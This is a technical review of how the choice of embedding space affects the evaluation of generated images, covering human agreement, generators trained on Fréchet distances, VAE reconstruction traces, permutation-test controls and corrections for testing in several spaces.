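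These results shouldn't be credited to VAE latents, because TiTok's tokens don't form a grid as Stable Diffusion's latents do. When Jia and colleagues replaced TiTok with VQ-VAE or VQGAN, whose codes do form a grid, agreement with people fell sharply. On HPDv3, the normalised squared error rose from 0.017 with TiTok to 0.114 with VQ-VAE and 0.123 with VQGAN. FID's error was 0.043, so counts of grid tokens did worse than the score they were meant to improve on.

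This gives some reason to doubt that VAE latents would match human judgement well, but nobody seems to have compared a Gaussian kernel on these latents with human ratings.

### Medical scans

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues found that encoders trained on medical images did not agree better with human judgement than encoders trained on ordinary photographs. They compared eleven encoders, seven trained on ImageNet photographs and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical images. They also trained 16 generators, four on each of four collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Five specialists with medical degrees then tried to tell the generated images from real ones and rated how realistic they looked.

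The encoders trained on photographs ranked the generators consistently and mostly in line with the specialists, while the medical encoders gave unstable rankings. For CT scans of the liver, the specialists most often accepted images from a generator trained with a technique called DiffAugment. An Inception network trained on photographs placed that generator's images closest to the real images among the four generators, but the same type of network trained on medical images placed them farthest away. Unfamiliarity with CT scans can't explain that result, because RadImageNet, the medical training set, contains about 300,000 CT images.

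Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease focus on small regions, which makes them poorly suited to evaluating a whole image. RadImageNet also came from a single radiology facility, so its images may not represent scans made elsewhere.

The specialists' verdicts are imprecise because each of the five judged only ten generated images per model, giving 50 answers per model. For the liver scans, they accepted 34 percent of the DiffAugment images and 20 percent of those from the generator trained without augmentation, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. Woodland and colleagues describe the correlation between SwAV distances and the specialists' ratings as significant, but its p-value was 0.064, above their threshold of 0.05. The evidence against the medical encoders therefore comes more from their erratic rankings than from any precise measure of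 agreement with people.

### Artificial weather

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, had six programs add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from a car. They measured how far each result lay from real photographs of the same conditions in CLIP space. They also asked a panel of three AI models, each of which can interpret images, to accept or reject every result. For the four programs based on generative AI, the two measures gave different orders:

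| Program | CLIP distance | Accepted by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Image-1 | 46.5 | 85.8% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 53.7 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 90.2% |
| Flux Kontext | 99.9 | 62.6% |

OpenAI's program ranked first by CLIP distance but third with the panel. The panel had no human members, so this is at best indirect evidence about human judgement. The panel's members also disagreed a good deal. One accepted 99 percent of the real photographs but only 44 percent of the edited ones.

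The two measures also had different criteria. The panel had to reject a picture if the weather looked false or if the edit had changed the scene, for example by removing a car. The CLIP distance compared the picture with real bad weather, not with the original photograph. Of the rejections of OpenAI's pictures, 74 percent were solely for changes to the scene. The rest, which involved unrealistic weather, made up roughly 4 percent of all verdicts on its pictures, compared with about 2 percent for Qwen's. Most of the apparent disagreement over OpenAI's program may therefore have little to do with realism.

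Night scenes are a better example of a failure in the embedding. The panel accepted 96 percent of the night scenes by Qwen and Gemini and 100 percent of the real ones. Yet every program's night scenes lay at least 65 times as far from the real ones as held-out real photographs did. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall brightness and colour dominate the vectors of both CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so neither captures whether headlights and street lamps look right.

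### What single images cannot reveal

Even a perfect match with human judgements of realism would not make a space the best one for a two-sample test. Let r be the share of real images that people call real, and g the share of generated images that they call real. With equal numbers of each, the human error rate e satisfies

$$r-g=1-2e$$

However single images are sorted, this difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. An error rate of 33 percent therefore means that the total variation distance is at least 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. From an error rate of 50 percent, we cannot tell how far apart the distributions are. A generator that painted flawless portraits but no landscapes could fool everyone who judged its pictures one by one, even if half of human painting were missing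 from its output. The same limit applies to the 58 percent accuracy on AI art.

The strongly guided DiT in Stein and colleagues' experiment is close to a real case. They deliberately included it as a model with convincing but less varied images. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. In DINOv2 space, sets of 100 images from one ImageNet class scored an average of 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for ordinary DiT and 5.6 for the guided version. People saw none of this loss, and their error rate was higher for the guided version than for any of the other ten ImageNet generators.

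The guided version had the second-lowest Fréchet distance of the eleven generators in DINOv2 space, but the highest in Inception space. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the DINOv2 distance emphasises realism more than variety. Measured against human judgements of realism, Inception's ranking of this generator is its worst mistake on ImageNet, but it would have been more useful than DINOv2's to a curator who wanted to know whether the distribution had changed.

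Inception does not reliably detect lost variety either. GigaGAN's variety differed from that of the training images much more than most diffusion models' did, yet its FID was better than several of theirs. Stein and colleagues conclude that lost variety does not explain FID's general disagreement with people. MAE may be even worse at this. Its Vendi scores were 1.10 for real photographs, 1.08 for ordinary DiT and 1.07 for the guided version, so nearly all its vectors pointed in almost the same direction. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth would magnify the small differences between them, so an MMD test in MAE space might still detect the loss of variety.

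Real photographs can also lie far from a reference set. Sarıtaş and Ekenel compared CelebA-HQ, a collection of real celebrity photographs, with the faces in FFHQ. The Fréchet distance was 72.4 with Inception, 34.1 with CLIP and 232.3 with DINOv2. Faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ, scored 4.7, 2.2 and 53.3. People would presumably accept the CelebA-HQ photographs as real, but the two collections differ in subjects and framing, so a two-sample test would be right to reject equality.

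## What if the generator was built in, or trained on, the space that judges it?

The evidence that DINOv2 agrees well with human judgments comes mostly from 2023. Since then, some developers have built generators that work in a space of DINOv2 features, and others have trained generators to minimize a Fréchet distance. If the curator measures the generated images in the same space, a small distance may show only that the training worked. The problem predates these methods, because a generator can also pick up the features behind a score unintentionally.

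### Matching ImageNet classes

The vectors behind FID are one linear layer away from scores for the ImageNet categories, and none of those categories is "face" or "person". *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of generated face images affected FID most. These were usually outside the face, where Inception detected things like bow ties, seat belts and mortarboards.

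They then tested how far FID could fall without any improvement in the images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights until the weighted collection had the lowest possible FID against the training photographs. Finally, they drew 50,000 faces at random, using the weights as probabilities. The generator stayed the same throughout, and only the mix of its images changed. These are the Fréchet distances for the faces in four embeddings:

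| Embedding | Trained on | Random faces | Reweighted faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet images and labels | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet images and labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | ImageNet images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | Internet images and captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The faces with the largest weights looked no better than those with the smallest, even though FID fell by two thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Both groups contained realistic faces and obviously flawed ones. KID fell just as sharply, so changing the statistic would not have exposed the trick.

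The reweighting would have improved the distribution if StyleGAN2 had produced too few bow ties, and a two-sample test should detect that improvement. But CLIP should encode bow ties too, and the CLIP distance barely changed. That distance can differ substantially between sets of images, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw a difference of about 40 percent in another comparison, where the images differed visibly in quality.

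The table also suggests that one ImageNet classifier is a less independent check on another than a network trained on a different task. ResNet-50 and Inception have different architectures, but they learned from the same images and labels, and the reweighting lowered both distances considerably.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier. On faces, its FID was close to StyleGAN2's and its images were about as varied, but they had many more distortions. StyleGAN2 had the better CLIP distance, and people had preferred its images in an earlier study. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the classifier's features leaked into the generator, which then reproduced the ImageNet-like aspects of the photographs more faithfully than the faces.

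### Training on the distance itself

A more direct method is to use the distance as the training objective. In *Fast Inference in Denoising Diffusion Models via MMD Finetuning*, Aiello, Valsesia and Magli (2023) finetuned diffusion models that generate images in very few steps to minimise an MMD with KID's cubic kernel on Inception vectors. They then measured the Fréchet distance in both Inception and CLIP space.

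With five steps, the distance for CIFAR-10 fell by 83 percent in Inception space and 84 percent in CLIP space. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it fell by 86 and 59 percent, and for ImageNet by 75 and 48 percent (the last figure is recalculated from the published scores). Aiello and colleagues infer that some of the improvement was overfitting to Inception, but most of it seems to have been real. Training on Inception vectors lowered the ImageNet FID from 131.5 to 33.1, and training on CLIP vectors instead lowered it to 27.5. The high starting FID

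shows that the original five-step images had many flaws that either embedding could help correct.

Much less of the improvement carries over when the generator is already good. The Fréchet distance had been awkward to use in training because estimating a covariance matrix takes tens of thousands of images, while one training step handles about a thousand. Yang and colleagues solved this with running averages. After each batch, they update the mean of the generated vectors by

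$$\mu_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\mu_g+0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

and treat the average products of entries, from which the covariance follows, in the same way. The estimates draw on roughly the last thousand batches, but each step adjusts the generator only through the current batch.

They applied this to pMF-B, a small generator that produces pixels in a single step. The table gives its FD ratio, the distance divided by that of real validation photographs, after training in different spaces:

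| Space used for training | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

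Training in Inception space cut the Inception ratio by 76 percent but the CLIP ratio by only 10 percent. By FID, the resulting images are closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are, but in CLIP their squared distance is still 21 times that of the validation photographs. Training in DINOv2 space lowered the CLIP ratio more but raised the Inception ratio.

Generators can get a lower FID than real photographs without this kind of training, as RAE-XL did. BAR-L, which generates images as sequences of tokens, has an even lower FID of 1.01, but its average ratio over the six spaces is 3.57. The largest version of pMF reached an FID of 0.72 after training in Inception space, and its average ratio is 4.86.

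Yang and colleagues' images beat real photographs on FID for much the same reason that Chen's noise images did. They trained the generator to match the same mean and covariance that they then scored its images against. A fair check would therefore use different reference images as well as a different embedding.

People still preferred real photographs from the validation set to images from Yang and colleagues' best generator. In that study, 17 participants cast 2,929 votes on which of two three-by-three grids had the higher visual fidelity. They also preferred the generators trained on Fréchet distances in three spaces to the original versions, so this training had improved the images.

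### How much carries over?

Yang and colleagues used three of the six spaces in the average to train their best models: SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate average for the other three, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in that training. The average for the three training spaces can be calculated from the two published averages. JiT-H, the other generator in the table, is a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps but needs only one after the extra training.

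| Images | Average FD ratio, training spaces | Average FD ratio, other spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JiT-H, original | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| JiT-H, trained on FD | 0.86 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, trained with AdvFD | 0.67 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H, original | 7.65 | 6.09 |
| pMF-H, trained on FD | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H, trained with AdvFD | 0.98 | 2.50 |

For JiT-H, training on FD reduced the ratio about sevenfold in the training spaces and about twofold in the spaces of three other encoders. The twofold reduction is the better estimate of how much the images improved, although three encoders don't fully measure image quality.

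AdvFD adds another encoder, which learns to maximize the Fréchet distance between real and generated images while the generator learns to minimize it. The generator therefore can't rely for long on a difference that the fixed encoders miss. This further improved results in the other spaces, but the generated images still fell well short of the real ones there.

Gao and colleagues also show that training on one fixed space can go too far, which they call Fréchet hacking. They took a finished generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In ordinary training of the smaller JiT-B, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4 percent between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 percent, so anyone tracking only FID would have kept training.

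Yang and colleagues deliberately pushed a model even further, optimising Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. FID fell from 3.31 for the original generator to 2.09, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the average ratio over six spaces rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

An average over several spaces is harder to exploit than a single space, but it is no longer an independent check once developers train on some of those spaces. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*, use neural networks to learn the means and covariances and reach an average ratio of 1.75. They too trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, so that average combines spaces used in training with others.

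### What a VAE hides

A latent diffusion model learns the distribution of VAE latents. If it learns well, its images should lie close to its training images in that space, even if they have faults that show up in other spaces. This could be one more reason for the low VAE value on AI art. A small distance was likely but not guaranteed, because the model is trained to remove noise from latents, which doesn't directly minimise MMD, and the human paintings in that test were not its training set.

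The generated images have also been through the VAE's decoder, which leaves a trace that the latents can miss. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b. The encoder keeps a and discards b, and the decoder turns a into the image (a, 0). Every generated image therefore has b = 0, whereas in real images both numbers vary and b is almost never 0. But if the diffusion model has learned the distribution of a perfectly, real and generated images have identical distributions in the latent space, and a test there can't separate them, however many images it uses.

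The difference becomes visible if one encodes and decodes each image and checks how much it has changed. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and d for a distance between images, the reconstruction error is

$$r(x)=d\big(x,\,D(E(x))\big)$$

In the example, with d as the squared distance, r is b² for a real image and 0 for a generated one. Real autoencoders don't separate the two this exactly, but the principle holds. *AEROBLADE* (2024) measured d with LPIPS and found consistently lower errors for generated images than for real ones. The generator's own autoencoder usually gave the lowest error of the three tested, so the method could also help identify which model had made an image.

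How well this works depends on having the right decoder. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, used a frozen image encoder to measure how much a second pass through the autoencoder changed a picture. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real photographs, the test detected 94 to 100 percent of images from four Stable Diffusion versions when it used each version's exact decoder. With nearly identical versions of those decoders, it detected only 7 to 42 percent, and the low end of that range is barely above the false alarm rate.

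Ordinary image processing weakens the trace. Pandey trained a detector on real photographs and copies of them that had passed through an autoencoder, without using any generated images. On one benchmark, it did slightly better than a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. But resizing the images once and saving them as JPEGs, or blurring them mildly, lowered its score by 19 to 27 percentage points. Mukherjee and Chang's generated images had been saved as JPEGs and then resized, which probably removed much of any trace before their test began.

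The sizes of the real photographs also matter. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector finished 4.4 points ahead of a competitor or 9.7 points behind, depending only on how the real photographs were matched in size to the generated images.

Some of the trace does reach the latents. *EchoTrace* (2026) uses the latents of Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder to identify which generator made a face image. It crops each image without resizing, hides a quarter of the latent grid, and has a small network predict the hidden cells from their neighbours. The prediction errors identified generators more accurately than the latents did, and held up much better when the images were processed afterwards. Presumably the prediction accounts for most of the picture's content, leaving the small irregularities that differ between generators.

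The same autoencoder can therefore make generated images harder or easier to detect, depending on how it is used. A Gaussian kernel on the raw latents is sensitive to layout and colour, which vary so much among paintings that a faint trace adds little to MMD². If the curator used the reconstruction error as her embedding, a single number per image, the same test might separate the groups with very few images. The test would be legitimate, because the function is fixed and ignores the labels. But she would learn only that one group had passed through a particular decoder, which she may have known already, and not whether the generator's images resemble paintings by people.

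Matching the mean and covariance of VAE latents also guarantees little about the pictures. Liu and colleagues trained generators to match only these statistics in four spaces: raw pixels, the latents of Stable Diffusion's VAE, the latents of a more semantic VAE, and the features of a pretrained image encoder. The results improved in that order, and only the last space gave reasonable images, with an FID of 3.13. Training difficulties may partly explain the failures, but the results still suggest that pictures that make no sense could have a small Fréchet distance on Stable Diffusion's latents.

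### Generators built in semantic spaces

Some recent generators produce the features of a pretrained encoder, such as DINOv2, and a decoder then turns these into pixels. The native latent space of these generators is semantic. Mukherjee and Chang's scale from AI-naive to AI-native put CLIP at one end and the VAE at the other, but these generators have no such separation between semantic and native spaces.

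In *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models*, Seri, Malnick and Avidan (2026) compared how images are arranged in VAE and semantic latent spaces. For each prompt, they found the images with the most similar captions and averaged their latents. They then measured what share of the whole collection lay closer to this average than the fifth-nearest of those images. The share was 5 to 56 times larger in a VAE's latent space than in the latent spaces of two semantic generators. So a test in a generator's own latent space compares mostly appearance if that space is a VAE's, and mostly content if it is semantic.

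Seri and colleagues use these averages to start the generation process slightly closer to relevant real images. One of the generators they tried it on, SeFi-Image, produces a latent based on DINOv2 along with a second one for texture. On MS-COCO prompts, the scores disagreed about whether the method helped:

| SeFi-Image on MS-COCO | FD in DINOv2 | CMMD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sampling | 475.1 | 0.559 | 37.32 |
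| With retrieved images | 470.6 | 0.602 | 31.60 |

The new method looks about 1 percent better in DINOv2 and 8 percent worse by CMMD. Seri and colleagues call CMMD "the more independent of the two" because the generator works in a DINOv2-based space and the method computes its averages there.

That is a sensible reason to give CMMD more weight, but dependence may not have caused the disagreement. They also tested an older method, Reference-Mean Guidance, on Scale-RAE, which generates SigLIP2 features and has no connection to DINOv2. There, too, the DINOv2 distance improved slightly, by 2 percent, while CMMD got 28 percent worse. If anything, one would have expected CMMD to be biased in Scale-RAE's favour, since SigLIP2, like CLIP, learned from images with text. And on anime and paintings, both scores were better with the new method for SeFi-Image. One reversal can't show how much a generator's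 score benefits from a shared space.

### What independence requires

If the curator wants to claim that generated images resemble human ones, she should use an embedding that played no part in making the generator. That rules out the generator's latent space, any space used in its training objective, and any encoder whose features it learned to imitate. Several leading latent diffusion models are trained to imitate the features of a pretrained encoder. If that encoder was DINOv2, an average that includes DINOv2 is not independent of those models, though it is independent of JiT-H.

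A developer who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the lowest FID has optimised FID, though less efficiently than by training on it. Such selection is routine and easier to overlook than training. Yang and colleagues ran every generator in their human study at its best settings by FID, and Seri and colleagues chose the strength of Reference-Mean Guidance by the lowest KID.

An embedding completely independent of the generator is probably out of reach. LPIPS is part of the training loss of Stable Diffusion's VAE, and many encoders were trained on overlapping collections of internet images. The results with reweighted faces suggest that a practical compromise is to prioritize a different training task and different training data over a different architecture.

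Testing a generator in the space it was built in or trained on doesn't raise the false alarm rate of a permutation test, as long as the developers never used the particular images in the test. It does change what we can infer about the pictures from the result. Normally, images with similar CLIP vectors are likely to be similar in other ways too, because many features of pictures vary together. Training on the CLIP distance weakens that connection, so a small distance becomes poor evidence of similarity outside CLIP.

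A large distance, on the other hand, is more convincing when the generator was trained on the space that judges it. Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B to match real photographs in SigLIP2 space, yet its ratio there was still 3.61. Because the training directly targeted that gap, no one can blame what remains on an embedding unfavorable to the generator.

### Testing a generator against its own target

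The native space is the right one when a developer wants to know whether a diffusion model has learned the distribution of latents it was supposed to learn. The reference should then be encoded training images, which the developer can compare with latents taken straight from the generator, before decoding. For a curator, that comparison would mix up two ways of producing latents, but the developer wants to find any mismatch between them.

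If the latents match but the decoded pictures differ clearly from the training images in DINOv2 space, the autoencoder is probably discarding something that DINOv2 records, and more training of the diffusion model won't help. If the latents differ, the diffusion model has room to improve. Repeating the comparison with encoded held-out images would show whether the match extends beyond the training set.

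The same applies to FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider it highly reliable for tracking a single training run, and they say that FID gains from small changes in settings usually correspond to better images. They warn about comparing generators with substantially different designs or training, because one may reproduce ImageNet features better for reasons unrelated to image quality. For those comparisons, they recommend confirming any improvement with a Fréchet distance computed on features that were not learned from ImageNet.

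## How should an embedding be chosen and justified?

A permutation test keeps its false alarm rate with any embedding, so a badly chosen embedding causes no visible error. The test misses a difference that matters, or rejects because of one that doesn't. The curator therefore has to decide what she wants to claim and collect evidence that her embedding suits that claim before she compares the paintings.

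She should begin by writing down a claim specific enough for a test to refute, such as "the generated paintings show the same subjects in the same proportions as the human ones". "The generated paintings resemble the human ones" is too vague because it doesn't say in what respect. Mukherjee and Chang likewise say that the embedding should suit the relationships that matter, such as visual similarity for art, and they leave the choice of reference set in a lawsuit to legal argument. They also describe the kernel as a stand-in for the law's "ordinary observer". DreamSim seems better suited to that role than the CLIP space they mainly use, because its developers fitted it to what people notice at a glance.

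Next she should list which changes ought to count and which ought not to. A loss of sharpness should count for a claim about brushwork but not for one about subjects, where file format and scan resolution shouldn't count either. No embedding responds to exactly the changes she wants to count. If hers responds to something that shouldn't count, she has to make the two groups alike in that respect beforehand, for instance by saving every picture at the same size and compression. Traces of earlier processing will remain even then.

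### Matching the claim to a space

| Claim | Suitable space | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The groups share subjects and styles | CLIP | CLIP also records compression, sharpening and resizing, so a rejection may have nothing to do with subject or style |
| The groups look alike to people | DreamSim, or LPIPS for pictures with matching layouts | The human votes behind both concerned the similarity of single images, not realism or whole collections |
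| The generator has learned its latent target | The latents of its own VAE | Faults that the encoder discards or the decoder adds stay hidden |
| The groups differ in some way | Several spaces, or a classifier trained to tell the groups apart | The difference may be trivial, such as a file format |

A large p-value supports a claim of similarity only as far as the curator can show that the test would have detected a relevant difference.

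To look for any difference, she could train a classifier on half of the pictures to tell human from generated ones, then count how many of the other half it classifies correctly. If the two groups have the same distribution, it should get about half right. With 100 held-out pictures of each kind, about 113 correct answers out of 200 would reject equality at the 0.05 level. She wouldn't have to choose the relevant features in advance, but the classifier needs many pictures to find them. Chen tried a small neural network on Inception vectors with 200 images per group. Across four kinds of change in two collections, it rejected equality in 3 to 30 percent of runs, while ZID, which combines six fixed statistics, did so in 62 to 97 percent. With a few hundred paintings, using several fixed embedding spaces is probably better.

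### Claims about usefulness

No embedding distance can settle a claim that isn't about similarity, such as whether generated scans help train a diagnostic classifier. A hospital may want such scans when it has few real examples of a disease. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven distances predict how well this works. They had 78,537 training photographs of eyes without referable glaucoma and 2,616 with it. They saved ten checkpoints of StyleGAN3, a GAN, as its FID improved, and built a separate training set for each by making up the shortfall with 75,921 of its generated images. They then trained two classifiers on each set.

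All seven distances ranked the checkpoints mostly in reverse order of how useful their images were for training. In about 38 of the 45 pairs, the checkpoint with the higher (worse) FID produced the more useful training images. A distance based on RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, did hardly any better. The distances also agreed closely with one another, although they used four different networks, so agreement between embeddings doesn't show that any of them measures what matters for a task.

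For two diffusion models, Wu and colleagues found no significant relationship in either direction. This evidence is weaker because they had only seven versions of each model, and a rank correlation across seven items has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. They don't claim to know what caused the reversal, but they mention reduced variety, too few difficult cases and images that didn't quite fit their labels. Anyone who wants generated images for training should test them by training a model on them.

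### Independence and controls

The embedding should also be independent of the generator. The curator may be unable to check this for a commercial generator, in which case using two embeddings trained on different tasks is safer than using one.

A *negative control* compares two groups that should not differ. Random halves of one collection of human-made images are the easiest choice, but they mainly check the software, because a correctly programmed permutation test has the right false alarm rate on them by construction. Chen ran this check 500 times on real photographs, and the test rejected in 4.8 percent of runs at the 0.05 level. Twenty runs would be too few, because a sound test gives 3 or more false alarms in 20 runs about 8 percent of the time. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski saw as many as 3 in 20 runs in some settings, but 35 in 760 such runs with Gaussian kernels, or 4.6 percent.

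A more demanding negative control compares human paintings of the same kind from two sources, such as two museums' scans, prepared in the same way as the pictures in the real comparison. If the test rejects here, differences in scanning or in the museums' holdings are enough to cause a rejection and could also explain one for the generated group.

A *positive control* makes a change of known size and checks that the test detects it. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski changed the vectors, but the curator should change the images, because she also needs to know whether the embedding records the change. Suppose she wants to claim that a generator reproduces brushwork. She takes 400 other paintings by humans, splits them at random into two groups of 200, blurs one group by the smallest amount that she would consider a failure, and runs the test. She repeats this with new splits. Twenty rejections in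 twenty runs would suggest that the test detects such a blur at least 86 percent of the time, though this figure is less certain because the runs share paintings.

If the real comparison then gives a large p-value, she can say that a blur of this size is unlikely. She can't say the same about colour until she has planted a colour change. She should also plant changes that should not matter, such as an extra round of JPEG compression. If the test often rejects because of them, she needs better-matched files or a different embedding.

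The paintings for these controls should be separate from those in the test. If she chose an embedding by experimenting on the human paintings she later tests, her choice could depend on which pictures are labeled "human", and shuffling the labels afterwards wouldn't reproduce that dependence.

### Settings to fix in advance

The curator should fix the kernel, the number of images and how she prepares them before she computes any result. If she doesn't know what kind of difference to expect, MMDAgg's default collection of kernels is a reasonable choice, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend it. If she didn't fix the number of images, she could add ten at a time until p fell below 0.05, which would make a false positive more likely.

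The images and their embeddings must be prepared without using the group labels. In one analysis, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each group's own mean from its vectors before shuffling. This made the observed difference between the means exactly zero, while the shuffled groups still had different means, so they treat the rejection counts from that analysis as descriptive only. Sharpening only the scans, or cropping frames only from the generated pictures, would create a similar problem.

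She should also decide how to express the size of the difference, since a p-value doesn't measure it. MMD² alone isn't enough because its value depends on the kernel's scale. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant. This rescaling doesn't change the p-value. She can instead report the MMD² as a fraction of the MMD² for a planted change, or for a gap between human styles, in the same space.

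### Testing in several spaces

Some claims require tests in more than one embedding space, and each extra test adds a chance of a false rejection. Holm's correction keeps the probability of *any* false rejection at or below the chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It rejects each null hypothesis in turn, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off. With three spaces at the 0.05 level, the cut-offs are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

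To see why this works, suppose the groups have equal distributions in m₀ of the spaces. When the procedure reaches the first of those spaces, at least m₀ p-values remain, so the cut-off is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of those m₀ p-values to be α/m₀ or less, which has probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This bound holds even if the spaces aren't independent, and independence can't be assumed here because DreamSim contains a version of CLIP.

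The correction needs enough relabellings. With 500, no p-value can fall below 0.002. If a curator tested six spaces at the 0.01 level, the strictest cut-off would be 0.0017, so the test could never reject anything.

Holm's correction is stricter than necessary when spaces overlap. If three spaces always gave the same p-value, there would in effect be only one test, but the smallest p-value would still have to pass a cut-off of α/3. A *maximum statistic* adapts to the overlap. The curator shuffles the labels, computes MMD² in every space with the same shuffled labels, standardises the results and keeps the largest. For relabelling b and space j, this is

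$$T_b=\max_j\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2_{j,b}}{s_j}$$

where s_j is the standard deviation of MMD² in space j over all the relabellings, including the observed one. Without the division, a space with generally large values would dominate. The p-value is the share of relabellings, again counting the observed one, with a T at least as large as the observed T.

Using the same shuffled labels in every space preserves the dependence between the spaces. Chen relies on the same principle for ZID, where repeating the whole calculation for each relabelling keeps the p-value valid however strongly the parts depend on one another. This calibration assumes that the groups are equal in all the spaces taken together, so a small p-value indicates that the images differ somewhere. Holm's correction is safer for identifying the spaces in which they differ.

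The overlap between embedding spaces varies a good deal. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026), which tests summaries of the shape of data, compared the statistics from three embeddings across relabellings. The statistics from two of the embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.936, and both were much less closely related to those from the third. The paper notes that even a high correlation doesn't remove the need for a correction.

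An average of normalised distances, such as the average FD ratio, is convenient for ranking generators, but it hides differences between embeddings. Yang and colleagues trained one version of pMF-B on the Fréchet distance in ConvNeXt-v2 and another on the distance in DINOv2. The two versions have nearly identical average ratios over six spaces, 8.46 and 8.47, but their ratios are 0.98 and 2.91 in Inception space, and 4.93 and 2.11 in DINOv2 space.

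The average can also serve as a test statistic if the curator recomputes it for every relabelling. It works better than the maximum when every space shows a moderate difference, but worse when only one space shows a large difference. For example, suppose that three spaces are independent and that their standardised values follow a bell curve when the two sets of images differ only by chance. If all three values are 1.5, the average gives a p-value of 0.005 and the maximum gives 0.19. If one value is 3.5 and the others are zero, the average gives 0.02 and the maximum gives 0.0007. Chen uses a compromise between the two for the six parts of ZID. This method multiplies the smallest of the six tail probabilities by 6, the next by 6/2, the next by 6/3 and so on, and keeps the smallest product.

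### Choosing a space after seeing the results

Reporting only the smallest p-value from several spaces is invalid for the same reason as reporting only the best of several kernels. With three independent spaces, the curator would raise a false alarm about 14 percent of the time instead of 5. The shuffling no longer makes a fair comparison, because she picked the best of three spaces for the observed labels but measured every shuffled set of labels in that same space.

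*Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) makes this point about choosing a kernel for tests of independence, which use the same kind of shuffling. It gives two remedies, which are to make the choice on a separate part of the data or to repeat the entire choice within every relabelling. The maximum statistic takes the second approach, so no images have to be set aside.

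Someone who has already looked at several embeddings can still report them honestly. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, for example, names one main analysis and presents the others as sensitivity checks. It also states that these choices were not preregistered, so the p-values together are not a corrected, confirmatory result.

A company that wants to show that its images are *no different* can choose an embedding that barely captures the difference. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this, and it helps the company's case by making the p-values larger. Requiring a positive control guards against this abuse.

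### Has an image service changed its model?

Customers of online image services have reason to ask whether they are getting the advertised model. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes how a platform might advertise DALL·E 3 but secretly run the cheaper Stable Diffusion v1.4. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used an MMD test to compare commercial language model services with the models they claimed to offer. They tested 31 services for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the outputs of 11 followed a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights.

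The following example and its results are invented. In January, a design studio saved one image from a service for each of 200 prompts. In June, it sends the same prompts again and compares the two sets of images in CLIP, DreamSim and the latents of Stable Diffusion's VAE. It chose these embeddings, the median-bandwidth Gaussian kernel and the 0.05 significance level beforehand. Because each prompt supplies one image to each set, the studio shuffles the January and June labels only within prompts.

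| Space | p-value | Holm cut-off | Reject equality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE latents | 0.004 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| DreamSim | 0.02 | 0.025 | Yes |
| CLIP | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

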